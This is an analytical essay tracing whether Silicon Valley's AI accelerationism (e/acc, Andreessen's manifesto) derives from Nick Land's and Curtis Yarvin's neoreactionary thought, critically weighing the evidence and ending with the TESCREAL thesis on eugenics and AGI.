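# Is Silicon Valley's AI accelerationism rooted in neoreactionary and far-right thought?

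## Accelerationism and neoreaction before 2022

Accelerationism is the view that societies should speed up the technological and economic forces of capitalism. It has left-wing, right-wing and non-partisan versions. The best known today is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its members want to develop artificial intelligence and other technology as fast as possible, with little regulation. Neoreaction is older than e/acc and grew out of the blog of Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer. Neoreactionaries reject democracy and equality and want states to operate like companies.

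Critics argue that e/acc and the techno-optimism of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen descend from neoreaction, chiefly through the English philosopher Nick Land. In *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona writes that both tech billionaires and far-right ideologues have taken up Land's ideas. A New Yorker profile, which Kritik Bakis reposted as *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), ranks Land among the most influential reactionary thinkers of the time. Andreessen and e/acc's proponents trace their views mainly to physics and free-market economics. Andreessen's 2023 manifesto denies that the machinery of capitalism is "anti-human". The philosopher Vincent Lê contrasts that claim with Land's outlook in an Aeon essay, carried by QOSHE as *The no-human future* (2026).

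Neoreaction and AI accelerationism could be connected in four ways. A writer can borrow ideas from a text. Two writers can draw on the same earlier source, which makes their views look alike even if neither has read the other. Austrian free-market economics, which shaped Yarvin's thinking, is an obvious candidate for such a source. People can know or pay each other. Groups with quite different beliefs can also become political allies because they want the same thing from a government. Each connection needs its own evidence, because one can exist without the others. For example, Land based his best-known political essay on Yarvin's blog in 2012, but according to the New Yorker profile, they first met in early 2026, on a stage in San Francisco, and did not seem to have much to say to each other.

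Proving that e/acc descends from neoreaction would not show that its claims about markets or machines are false, and rejecting them for their origins would be the genetic fallacy. Ideas can also change politics as they pass between writers, as when Land took his central idea from two French left-wing radicals. Yarvin himself often argues by ancestry. In a series of posts on the biologist Richard Dawkins, which Land quotes at length, Yarvin traces modern progressive opinion to the English Puritans of the seventeenth century and treats that origin as a large part of the case against it. A critic who dismissed e/acc solely for its origins would be arguing the same way. Knowing an idea's ancestry can still help a reader find premises that a later writer adopted without stating them.

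### Land at Warwick

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick. According to Lê, Land and the cyberfeminist philosopher Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) in 1995. This group of students, artists and theorists included Mark Fisher, later a well-known critic of neoliberalism, and the musician Kode9. Its members were fascinated by feedback and thought that the self-regulating and self-amplifying loops of computing also governed genetics, markets and thermodynamics.

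Land's argument begins with *Anti-Oedipus*, a 1972 book by Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. In a short 2017 essay, *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land explains the debt using the example of a thermostat, a negative feedback circuit that keeps a temperature stable by correcting every departure from it. Deleuze and Guattari called the result of such circuits territorialization. They coined the word deterritorialization for the opposite movement, in which change feeds further change and things break loose from their fixed places. Capitalism does this to customs, families and nations. Deleuze and Guattari asked whether revolutionaries should pull their countries out of the world market or push its movement further, and they leaned towards the second option, to "accelerate the process". They hoped this would lead to liberation, but Land adopted their advice without sharing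 that hope.

From there, Land argues roughly that commerce pays for machines and machines widen commerce, creating a positive feedback loop. The loop has no purpose outside itself; it "grows in order to grow". In his account, this system computes through prices, so the market is part of the machinery and nobody can remove it while keeping the factories. In "Machinic Desire", an essay in his collection *Fanged Noumena*, he compares the attempt to freeing a worker from false beliefs by cutting out the cortex. As the loop intensifies, it replaces human labour and human owners with automatic processes, and it eventually produces intelligence itself. Land calls this self-reinforcing process, in which technology and markets act as one, technocapital.

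Land's most famous image therefore presents capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that must build itself out of the resources of its enemy, humanity. Taken literally, the idea is science fiction, but it can also be read more soberly as a claim that where capitalism is heading explains its history better than the intentions of the people who took part. Land also offers a biological precedent, comparing humans to the clay in Graham Cairns-Smith's theory of the first genes. Cairns-Smith, a chemist, had proposed that these genes formed on crystals in primitive clay, depended on them at first, and then did without them. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested that something similar was now happening in how information passes between generations.

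He gave this picture its best-known form in "Meltdown", a talk at a Warwick conference in the spring of 1994, before the CCRU formally existed. Its most quoted line is "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". The text includes a timetable that begins 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948 and 1980 and ends with 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half the one before, so the dates converge on 2012, but no meltdown happened that year.

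Commerce and technology do reinforce each other, and Land saw early that machine intelligence would attract enormous investment. According to the New Yorker profile, the AI build-out accounted for almost forty per cent of American economic growth as of 2025. But his argument also depends on a weaker claim, that laws, unions and states can only delay technocapital, never steer it. He mostly asserts this, and a process can feed itself and still be controlled, as a furnace is. The story about clay shows that a scaffold can lose its function, but it gives no reason to think that people will lose theirs.

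The critic Benjamin Noys, not Land, coined the word "accelerationism", using it to criticise French theorists who wanted to radicalise capitalism on the principle of "the worse the better". Lê dates the term to Noys's 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative* and adds that Noys acknowledged the connection with Land only in a later book. According to the New Yorker profile, Noys coined it in 2008 and was targeting Land from the start. Neo-Nazi groups also use the word for a different doctrine, that of provoking social collapse through terrorism.

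### Shanghai and "The Dark Enlightenment"

Land resigned from Warwick in 1998, had a breakdown after years of heavy amphetamine use, and moved to Shanghai in the early 2000s, where he worked as a journalist and edited travel guides. The Awl's *The Darkness Before the Right* says that even when he was a Marxist "of some sort", he mocked the academic left as nostalgic and cheered capitalism on. In Shanghai, he praised the war on terror and argued in the comment sections of neoconservative blogs. In 2012 he published a long serial essay, "The Dark Enlightenment", on a Shanghai magazine's website, and its title became a name for neoreactionary thought in general. Pollack (2012) noticed that the essay had disappeared from the site by that December.

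Land's *The Dark Enlightenment* is mostly a summary of Yarvin with commentary, as Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction a Basilisk* observes. Land argues that civilisation consists of people learning to care more about the future, and that elections lead them to care less. He borrows the core of this from the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe. In this argument, a king owns his country and has some reason to preserve its value, whereas an elected politician is a temporary caretaker who controls the proceeds but not the asset, and will strip it before the other party gets in. Voters go along, Land says, because each hopes to live at someone else's expense. His example is Greece inside the euro, which he describes as Greek spending at German interest rates. He concludes that "democracy consumes progress", and that people who value liberty should stop trying to win the vote and look for ways to leave.

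Parts of this are ordinary public-choice economics, the study of politicians and voters as self-interested actors, and many supporters of democracy would accept them. But they are not enough to support Land's conclusion that democracy consumes what industry produces. Land points out that industrialisation came before mass democracy and so cannot have been its product. That may be right, but the conclusion does not follow from it, and one badly run currency union is weak evidence for a law of history. Some of the supporting material is also poor. Land had to add a note warning readers about a quotation attributed to Benjamin Franklin that someone had probably invented in 1992.

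Much of the essay is about race. Land quotes with relish Yarvin's demand for evidence that all humans are born with the same potential for neurological development, and he treats anti-racism as a religious taboo that has replaced original sin. He rejects Nazism, mainly because he expects racial purists to lose to more modern rivals. In the last part he turns from existing races to what he calls the bionic horizon, the point at which a population becomes indistinguishable from its technology. He cites with approval John H. Campbell, an evolutionary theorist who imagined small elites rewriting their own genes and leaving *Homo sapiens* behind as a living fossil. Land shows little interest in skin colour here, but the idea is just as hostile to equality. The 2012 essay is plainly far-right, whatever one makes of the work of the 1990s.

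Readers disagree about how far Land's later positions continue his earlier work. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023), a sympathetic account, treats three decades of his writing as a single study of capitalism, artificial intelligence and the limits of human agency. Lê also sees a constant motive, the wish to deflate human self-importance. The media theorist McKenzie Wark, in Verso Books' *On Nick Land*, refuses to treat the later positions as already implicit in the early work. Pelotas Rios (2025), in *Nick Land for A Queer Accelerationism!*, finds many differences between the two periods and notes that Land himself assigns the early texts to "another life".

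Separating Land's account of capital from his attitude to authority resolves much of the disagreement. His account of capital changed little. In 2017 he was still writing that mankind is the "temporary host" of the process and not its master. His attitude to authority, however, reversed. In "Meltdown" he celebrated an anti-authoritarian tendency that would disable the programs sustaining every government, large or small, and he mocked hierarchy as "genetic baboonery". In 2012 he wanted a government that was efficient, secure and free of voters. This change needed a new premise, that the brake on technocapital is democracy in particular and not government as such. Nothing in the Warwick texts requires that premise, although their contempt for socialism and regulation made it easy to adopt. Wark's caution therefore seems right about Land's politics, and Palladium's reading seems right about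 his metaphysics.

### Yarvin's state as a company

Yarvin, who began blogging as Mencius Moldbug in 2007, started instead from a worry about violence. According to emptywheel's *Introduction To Yarvin’s Formalism*, he held that violence is the one human problem that really matters and that poverty or global warming can wait. His remedy, which he called formalism, is to write down who actually controls what and stick to it. He thought redistribution reopens that question every time, so it is basically impossible for a system to both uphold agreements and keep people equal. He saw voting as no better, and the quotation page *Curtis Yarvin* records his description of democratic politics as "a sort of symbolic violence", like settling a battle by counting the troops on each side.

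Yarvin's second reason for rejecting democracy came from his disappointment with libertarianism. Libertarians want a small state bound by a constitution, but Yarvin argued that sovereign power cannot be bound, because a constitution means whatever the people with power to interpret it decide, and a state left to itself will grow. He also denied that voters rule in a democracy. He argued that real power lies with the universities and the press, which he called the Cathedral, because they decide what respectable people may think, the government follows, and nobody can dismiss them.

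Yarvin reasoned that if sovereignty cannot be limited, someone should at least own it openly. Under the scheme he named neocameralism, a state is a business that owns a country. Its shares are tradable, and each carries one vote and a claim on the profit. Shareholders elect a board, which hires and fires the managers. Residents are customers, and their taxes are the company's revenue. They have no say in how it operates, but they may leave, and the fear of losing them is supposed to keep the service good. In Land's exposition, moving from democracy to this system would mean first identifying every privilege that lobbyists now pay for and who can grant it, then converting that influence into stock. Yarvin offered Frederick the Great's Prussia, Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai as the nearest precedents, but admitted that nobody had tried the full scheme. In a later design called Patchwork, many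 small companies of this kind would compete for residents across the world.

In a 2009 comment thread at Econlib, someone asked Yarvin what would stop the army from taking over. He answered that modern cryptography "obviates loyalty". If weapons fire only on codes that trace back to the shareholders, he argued, a rebellious general would have no working weapons. He has since put the doctrine more bluntly in Gray Mirror's *Monarchism and fascism today*, where he calls himself an absolute monarchist and asks for a "sovereign CEO" who is absolute yet accountable.

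The scheme depends most on its claim to be "accountable", and that claim is its weakest part. According to Compact's *The Fantasy of the CEO Monarch*, Yarvin misunderstands corporations and mistakes the way a firm such as Apple is run for monarchy. A board can dismiss a chief executive because courts and police outside the company will enforce the decision. A sovereign company would have no such outside enforcement, so its shareholders would rely on the codes, which in turn depend on the engineers and officers who look after the weapons. Residents would be even less secure. Leaving a country is harder than changing phones because another state has to let you in, and a government that maximises profit has good reason to get rid of people who cost more than they pay.

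### What each doctrine can do without

Neoreaction adds to accelerationism an answer to who should rule. Land's writing of the 1990s contains no constitution. Yarvin wants order, and his scheme doesn't need a machine superintelligence. A company-state might well ban a technology that threatened its revenue. The two men differ just as widely in temperament. The critic Elizabeth Sandifer, quoted by Torpedo the Ark, sees Yarvin as a utopian with a Silicon Valley faith that clever people can engineer their way out of anything, while Land's writing is full of tentacles and doom.

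Accelerationist and neoreactionary ideas can be held separately. A person can believe that technology and markets form a runaway loop without drawing a political programme from it, and Land pointed in 2017 to younger writers who did so under the label "unconditional accelerationism". A person can also want faster technology and believe that democracies are good at producing it, or want a chief executive in place of a parliament and take no interest in artificial intelligence. Xenogothic's *Centrism and the Business Ontology of Patchwork* (2018) argues that one can like a world of many small states without wanting them to be firms. Land joins the two doctrines by claiming that democracy slows technocapital, and a later writer who rejects that claim can use much of his work without becoming a neoreactionary. Showing neoreactionary influence on such a writer would therefore require evidence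 of hostility to democracy or equality, or of the idea of the state as a company, rather than just enthusiasm for growth.

### Left accelerationism

In 2013 the political theorists Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics", which adapted accelerationism to socialist ends. They accepted that capitalism had built extraordinary technology, but thought it now held that technology back, producing slightly better consumer gadgets when the technology could be freeing people from work. They complained that Land had mistaken speed for acceleration, because capitalism moves fast but always within the limits that profit sets. They wanted the left to take over capitalism's networks, logistics and computing power and plan with them, rather than smash them. One model was the computer system that Chile's socialist government began building in the early 1970s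 to manage the economy.

Left accelerationism depends on technology being separable from capitalism. Land replied that the separation is "wholly artificial", because anything able to feed acceleration consistently will "necessarily, or by essence, be capital". This reply is too easy. If whatever feeds acceleration counts as capital by definition, no planned economy could be a counterexample, however inventive, and we learn nothing about actual economies from the claim. Land was more convincing when he observed that by 2017 the left accelerationists seemed to have drifted back into traditional socialist politics.

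People who deny that accelerationism is right-wing can point to this branch, and they are partly right. Srnicek and Williams knew Land's work and cited it in their essay on high-frequency trading, as *Hyperstition Myth Science Cyclops* notes. *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis* even finds an echo of Land's "Cathedral" in the philosopher Reza Negarestani, whose essay is not antihuman. Writers can evidently borrow from Land without adopting his politics, so the general idea of acceleration has no fixed politics.

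Accelerationism has a socialist branch, but that doesn't show which branch e/acc grew from. E/acc's supporters praise capitalism and want more of it, which they are unlikely to have learned from a manifesto for moving beyond it. If they took anything from earlier accelerationists, Land is the likelier source.

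## What e/acc and the Techno-Optimist Manifesto took from Nick Land

In May 2022 an anonymous Twitter account called Beff Jezos introduced effective accelerationism as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", in a post quoted in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. By the start of June a user called Swarthy had written about it on Substack. The fullest early statement, Beff's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, followed in July and refers readers to Swarthy's piece as the "original post".

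Forbes revealed in late 2023 that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum machine learning at Google. Verdon says he wrote the movement's manifesto with another anonymous user, Bayeslord. At least three people contributed to the founding texts, so Verdon's explanation of his own motives does not establish what motivated the others.

### From heat to markets

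Verdon starts from the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis about the origin of life. Living things last only as long as they take in free energy (energy that can do work) and give off heat. England proposed that matter under a steady flow of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that absorb it better, a process he called dissipative adaptation. Verdon takes this to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). On this view, life copies itself because more copies use more energy, and evolution is a special case of thermodynamics. He also sees intelligence as a faster version of the same process, since an animal that spots patterns can find new sources of energy within its own lifetime.

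Verdon then describes states and companies as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. He calls capitalism "a form of intelligence" because it directs resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation as a whole. He also cites a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, that average fitness in a population rises in proportion to how much fitness varies, and infers that a society should protect its variety. He argues that regulators reduce variety, that they work from crude models of a chaotic system they can only partly observe, and that a chain of command fails if somebody corrupts the top of it. He advises letting the system adapt by itself and speeding it towards its limit, the "technocapital singularity", in keeping with the "will of the universe".

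The name for that limit comes from Land, whose "Meltdown" opens with Earth "captured by a technocapital singularity", as the New Yorker profile quotes it. Verdon uses the phrase without attribution, as something people often say. But he adds in a footnote to the sentence about capitalism and intelligence that this was "also something" Land emphasised in his "original founding text for accelerationism". The word "also" leaves open whether Verdon learned the idea from Land or noticed the agreement later. Either way, he knew of Land by July 2022 and regarded him as accelerationism's founder.

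Another footnote praises the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan's idea of network states, communities that would form online and then acquire territory. Verdon imagines an "archipelago" of them with different systems of government, competing for members and capital. This is much like Yarvin's Patchwork. But Verdon doesn't mention Yarvin or call for rule by shareholders, and some of his states could be democracies, so the resemblance is weak evidence of neoreactionary influence.

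### Verdon's own account

Verdon presents e/acc as growing out of his interest in physics. In Fridman's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, a podcast interview from December 2023, he says he wanted a theory of everything as a child, studied black holes, moved into quantum computing, and finally decided that thermodynamics governs the scale on which people live. He opened the anonymous account to try applying such ideas to societies and economies. Around the end of 2021, he thought pessimism about technology was spreading like a virus, and he wanted to engineer an equally viral optimism. Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* likewise presents e/acc as a counterforce to "degrowth and doomer movements", meaning people who want economies to shrink and people who expect AI to end in catastrophe.

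Land plays no part in Verdon's account, though Verdon doesn't repudiate him there either. But some of Verdon's vocabulary overlaps with Land's. He calls pessimism "hyperstitious", and hyperstition is Land's coinage for fictions that make themselves real. He says the movement's goal is for the "human techno-capital memetic machine" to become self-aware and engineer its own growth. To keep e/acc from becoming a cult, he recommends "deterritorialization in the space of ideas", using Deleuze and Guattari's term. Verdon could have picked up these words on Twitter without reading *Anti-Oedipus*, but they don't come from thermodynamics.

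Verdon does deny that e/acc is partisan. He tells Fridman that the movement is "not right wing or left wing fundamentally", more "up versus down", and that polls of its members came out fairly balanced, though he gives no figures. These remarks don't deny that e/acc drew on Land's ideas.

One passage in the interview comes closer to neoreaction. Verdon calls the wealth of billionaires a kind of "proof of stake voting", a reference to cryptocurrencies in which people with more coins have more say. He contrasts billionaires, who he says have shown they can allocate capital, with politicians who win elections by speaking well on television. Taken literally, the comparison would mean giving the rich more votes, as Yarvin's tradable shares would. But Verdon concludes that money is better left in private hands than given to the government, a milder view that is common among libertarians.

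In much of the rest of the interview, Verdon's views differ from Yarvin's. Verdon most fears a future in which a few companies and the state control AI. He wants open-source models, competing laboratories, and legal liability for whoever deploys a harmful system. He also argues that a company whose 10,000 employees all reported to one chief executive would stop functioning, even if that executive were an AI. Yarvin's sovereign CEO would presumably delegate, but Verdon's distrust of concentrated control makes him unlikely to support absolute monarchy.

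### What physics cannot supply

The physics is shakier than Verdon's confidence in it. He cites a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", which runs together three separate results. The one that matters here is Gavin Crooks's, which compares the chance that a system follows some path with the chance that it follows the same path backwards:

P(path) / P(reversed path) = e^(Q/kT)

Q is the heat that the system releases into its surroundings, T is their temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant. A path that releases a lot of heat is therefore very unlikely to run in reverse. For example, a shattered glass will not reassemble itself. The equation compares a path only with its own reversal, so it can't be used to predict whether someone will drop the glass. Verdon tells Fridman that paths which dissipate more heat are exponentially more likely, as though the equation ranked different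 futures. To rank different outcomes, England also needed to know how easily a system can reach each one, which depends on the system's details.

Even if Verdon were right about the physics, it would not favour markets over state ownership, because a state-owned power station gives off as much heat as a private one. Verdon also wants humanity to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use, starting with all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. He prefers this measure to happiness because it is hard to game, but a government could climb the scale through central planning or by wasting energy. Fisher's theorem doesn't support markets either, because it concerns heritable differences in reproduction, not which differences between companies or products a law should allow.

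Describing what happens also doesn't establish what people should want. A reader commenting on the *Notes* made this point by imagining a doctor who won't treat a cancer because the patient's decay is the will of the universe and will feed other organisms. When Fridman raises this kind of worry, Verdon answers that thermodynamics is like gravity, which people have to obey even if they don't believe in it. But if growth were a law of that kind, it would not need a movement, and regulators could not endanger it. And if belief in the future makes a good future more likely, as Verdon also holds, then physics leaves the outcome open and people have to choose.

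Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) argues chiefly that e/acc subordinates human dignity to a technological imperative "framed as inevitable". That is a fair objection to e/acc's appeal to the "will of the universe", but the charge of authoritarianism goes further and is hard to reconcile with Verdon's repeated attacks on centralised power.

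Verdon's case against regulation is essentially the economist Friedrich Hayek's, restated in the language of control theory. Hayek argued that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers. Verdon may have picked up the argument through Land, but Land also learned from Hayek. In Lê's *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Land says that in general spirit "Hayek is the guy", though he ranks the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises higher as a system-builder. Hayek's influence on both men is enough to explain why their views are similar on this point.

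Some critics attribute e/acc to Silicon Valley's own interests. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describes e/acc and its rival, effective altruism, as a "thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's old impulses. Breland's *Merchants of Death* traces e/acc to Land's writings but notes that its proponents keep their distance from him. The Mother Jones article quotes Beff calling charity a waste because a charity, unlike a corporation, is not a "self-sustaining/growing organism". Physics doesn't require this belief, but it suits people who invest in startups. If the veneer theory is right, the case that e/acc descends from Land is weaker, because his philosophy might be part of the veneer.

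### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), brought these ideas to a far larger audience in October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Its central point is that combining technology and markets creates "what Nick Land has termed the techno-capital machine", which Andreessen defines as an engine of perpetual "material creation, growth, and abundance".

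The term is Land's, but Andreessen's description is mostly economics. In his version, trade lets people specialise, which lowers prices and leaves people with more money to spend. Their new demand gives entrepreneurs a reason to invent more. He cites the futurist Ray Kurzweil for the idea that technological advances lead to further advances. Land wrote in 2017 that capitalism's destruction of itself is "what capitalism is", but Andreessen describes only what capitalism creates. He also defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", which puts people in charge of a process that Land believes uses them.

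A more uncomfortable debt is to the *Futurist Manifesto* of 1909, by the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti. Andreessen says he is paraphrasing "a manifesto of a different time and place" when he writes that technology must be "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown". Marinetti's line was about poetry. Ten years later he joined Mussolini and helped write the Fascist programme of 1919. Andreessen borrows his taste for struggle and speed but leaves out his praise of war. Readers who find this direct textual link ominous have some reason to, although it does not run through Land or Yarvin and Marinetti wrote the lines before he became a Fascist.

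Andreessen's statements about government are hard to reconcile with neoreaction. He wants America and its allies to be strong because "technologically strong liberal democracies safeguard liberty and peace". His list of enemies includes authoritarianism along with socialism and central planning, and he complains that experts are "unelected". He sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable. He adds that techno-optimists are "not necessarily" left-wing or right-wing, and he calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy".

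This last claim is not believable. Andreessen opposes a universal basic income, describes sustainability, tech ethics and "trust and safety" as parts of a "mass demoralization campaign", and calls deaths that a halted AI would have prevented "a form of murder". These are political positions with obvious consequences for regulators, but a free-market conservative could hold them without having heard of the Dark Enlightenment. Andreessen's later support for Donald Trump is separate from what he wrote in 2023.

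The manifesto closes with an alphabetical list of 56 "patron saints". Sorted by kind, with a few names that could go in either of two rows, it looks like this:

| Kind | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 20 | Bastiat, Collier, DeLong, David Friedman, Milton Friedman, Hayek, Kirzner, Lewis, McCloskey, Mises, Mokyr, Moyo, Nordhaus, Pareto, Ricardo, Romer, Schumpeter, Simon, Smith, Sowell |
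| Journalists, essayists and publicists | 11 | Brand, Gilder, Gurri, Kelly, Lane, Norberg, Paterson, Postrel, Ridley, Rossetto, Tupy |
| Scientists, mathematicians and inventors | 8 | Deutsch, Engelbart, Feynman, Fuller, Kurzweil, Lovelace, von Neumann, Wolfram |
| Philosophers and political theorists | 6 | Burnham, Carse, Land, Nietzsche, Russell, Sesardic |
| Historians and scholars of innovation | 5 | Christensen, Johnson, Juma, Morison, Turner |
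| Twitter accounts | 3 | BasedBeffJezos, bayeslord, PessimistsArc |
| Artists and poets | 2 | Marinetti, Warhol |
| Fictional characters | 1 | John Galt |

Economists make up more than a third of the list, and three of them (Hayek, Mises and Israel Kirzner) belong to the Austrian school. In the body of the text, Andreessen cites eleven economists and mentions Land once. The manifesto does not mention Yarvin. Counting names is a crude measure of influence, since one writer can supply the organising idea, and Andreessen took the term for his central idea, the "techno-capital machine", from Land. But his account of how that machine produces abundance comes from the economists.

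Admirers have read the manifesto that way. The newsletter Faster, Please! found nothing in it to disagree with, and its interview with Andreessen covered slow innovation, AI and the economics of growth.

Andreessen's regard for Land seems to go beyond a passing citation. According to the New Yorker profile, he has called Land his "favorite philosopher". In August 2025 his firm posted a conversation between him and James Ellis, host of the philosophy podcast Hermitix. The summary of Andreessen and Ellis's *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (2025) refers to e/acc's "thermodynamic roots", which is Verdon's account of its origins, and does not mention Land. Two months later the firm released an episode titled "Who Is Nick Land?". The description of Dell, Boyle and colleagues' *Monitoring the Situation #3* (2025), which also covers home batteries, calls him "Silicon Valley's favorite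 Dark Enlightenment philosopher". Whoever wrote that line knew about Land's politics and was content to advertise them. This is evidence that the firm finds Land interesting and attaches no stigma to him, but not that it agrees with his views on democracy.

### What they kept and what they dropped

The sharpest break with Land is over human survival. Land expects machines to replace people and doesn't mind, whereas Andreessen insists that people will always be the masters of technology. According to the New Yorker profile, when the musician Grimes asked Land in San Francisco in 2026 whether machines could serve human ends, he predicted that AI would persuade her that technology eating the universe is more beautiful.

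Verdon falls somewhere between them. As Beff, he wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance" to biological life, and he called himself a post-humanist who expects consciousness to move to other materials. Palladium concluded that anyone who takes artificial general intelligence seriously and wants to accelerate it is in effect working to replace humanity. Verdon gave Fridman a gentler forecast, in which humans augment themselves with AI and coexist with machines not tied to biology. Fridman raised AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour AIs over people. Verdon answered that customers do the selecting and will breed useful AI, as earlier humans bred wolves into dogs.

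The answer works as long as humans hold the money. But Verdon also believes the world will converge on whatever arrangement of matter grows fastest. If an economy without people grew faster than one with them, his principle would lead to Land's conclusion.

Andreessen defends his view with the theory of comparative advantage, which holds that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. He concludes that there will always be work for people. The theory shows that trade can benefit both sides, but not that a person's wage will cover their food, and comparative advantage did not keep horses in work. Neither man has really answered Land on this point, since both adopted his runaway process and simply assumed a happier outcome.

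Andreessen and Verdon differ from Land even more on democracy. Land told Lê that the Austrian economists are naive about politics. Ordinary property such as cash or shares exists by permission of a state, which can withdraw it. In Land's opinion, Yarvin's great discovery was sovereign property, which needs no higher authority to protect it because its owner is the state. Land thinks any theory of real capitalism needs some such notion. Andreessen and Verdon don't adopt one. They ask existing governments to regulate less, which is where Land thinks libertarians get stuck.

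The evidence on equality is less clear-cut. Andreessen writes that technology doesn't care about race, sex or nationality, and that anyone with a cheap laptop can contribute. Verdon wants every child in a basement to have access to AI. Nothing in either text resembles the racial passages of Land's 2012 essay. But Andreessen admires "technological supermen". His saints include James Burnham and Vilfredo Pareto, who both held that a minority rules in every society, and Neven Sesardic, who has defended research on the heritability of intelligence. Yarvin also draws on Burnham. These names suggest some shared reading on the right and a comfort with hierarchy, but the manifesto's argument doesn't depend on either.

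e/acc keeps Land's picture of technology and markets as one self-reinforcing loop, his idea that this loop thinks, and his advice to go along with it. Land still gives that advice, telling Sobchak in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* that nobody can command the process "but you can move with it". In the same interview he said that acceleration "isn't progress", only "a kind of entropy with speed attached", a claim Verdon and Andreessen would reject outright.

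### Complaints of dilution, and Land's reply

Some of the harshest reviews came from other accelerationists. Xenogothic (2023), in *Effective Accelerationism*, dismisses e/acc as a "rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism". Its writer, Mattie Colquhoun, still identifies as an accelerationist and was influenced by Mark Fisher and the CCRU, who thought speeding up capitalism would lead beyond it. Acid Horizon's *Effective Accelerationism*, a podcast with Colquhoun as guest, is subtitled "Nick Land for Tech Bros" and faults Andreessen for misunderstanding his own influences. Because Colquhoun contributed to both, they should not count as independent sources. Their criticism also weakens the simplest version of the claim that e/acc descends from Land. If Andreessen used Land's words but misunderstood them, he can hardly have inherited Land's doctrine, although he did make Land's name respectable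 among people who might go on to read him.

When Compact asked Land in late 2025 how far his influence in the technology industry went, he said he had "no idea" and was not in regular contact with anyone there. He said people imagine that he had a "wacky, drug-fueled thought" which passed into Silicon Valley, but that the picture is "completely the other way" and the future is reaching back to both him and the industry. This is consistent with his philosophy but useless as historical evidence, because any resemblance between his writing and the industry would confirm it. His admission that he doesn't know his influence is more informative. He also told Compact that Trump's return had left him in "back to the drawing board mode" and that he could not pretend to have foreseen it.

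Land now has more contacts in technology. Richard Craib, founder of the AI-run hedge fund Numerai, flew him to San Francisco in early 2026, and Land spent the week meeting people in the industry. The New Yorker profile describes starstruck young employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Midjourney gathered around him at a fire pit, asking questions about the universe and human destiny that did not suggest particularly right-wing sympathies. E/acc was nearly four years old by then, so the scene is evidence of Land's current audience but offers little evidence of how the movement began.

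## The TESCREAL argument and the rationalists' contact with neoreaction

In an April 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argued that Silicon Valley's AI ambitions also have roots in eugenics, the project of improving humanity by controlling who has children. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, presents the paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an explanation of how artificial general intelligence (AGI) became a dominant goal in the field. AGI means, roughly, a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can.

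TESCREAL is an acronym for seven outlooks that Gebru and Torres think belong together. A guide to the paper by Globaia describes them along these lines:

| Outlook | Central idea | Leading figures |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become healthier, cleverer and eventually "posthuman" | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom, Max More |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can grow without limit, through technology and free markets | Max More, Tom Morrow |
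| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon bring a rupture in human history | Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism | Posthuman beings should spread through the universe and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is one of the most important subjects to reason about | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation should decide how to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
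| Longtermism | Shaping the far future well matters more than almost anything happening now | Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Hilary Greaves |

### From eugenics to AGI

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves, as Jaiswal explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), a summary of their paper. The first began with Francis Galton in the decades after Darwin and faded in the 1970s. Its followers encouraged people with desirable traits to have more children and tried to stop others from having any. California started sterilising people in 1909, and the Nazis later used its programme as a template. The second wave came in the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of changing people within a single generation, by private choice rather than state order.

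The biologist Julian Huxley connects transhumanism and eugenics. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. (Globaia's guide has him developing transhumanism during his presidency, but the essay came first. He had openly supported eugenics well before writing it.) Max More co-founded the Extropy Institute, the first organised transhumanist group, in 1988. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active Extropians in the 1990s. Bostrom later helped found longtermism, and Yudkowsky started the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the blog LessWrong. In Globaia's guide, Bostrom appears under four of the seven headings and Yudkowsky under three. Goertzel, who also took part in Extropian circles, popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" and wanted to build a "transhuman"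 version of it.

These links between people and institutions are the best-supported part of the paper. They help explain why a few enthusiasts worked on AGI and funded it when most AI researchers avoided the subject. They explain less about the present race, because large companies had good commercial reasons to join it whether or not they knew Bostrom's ideas. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that people who work on AGI may not recognise how close they are to these ideas.

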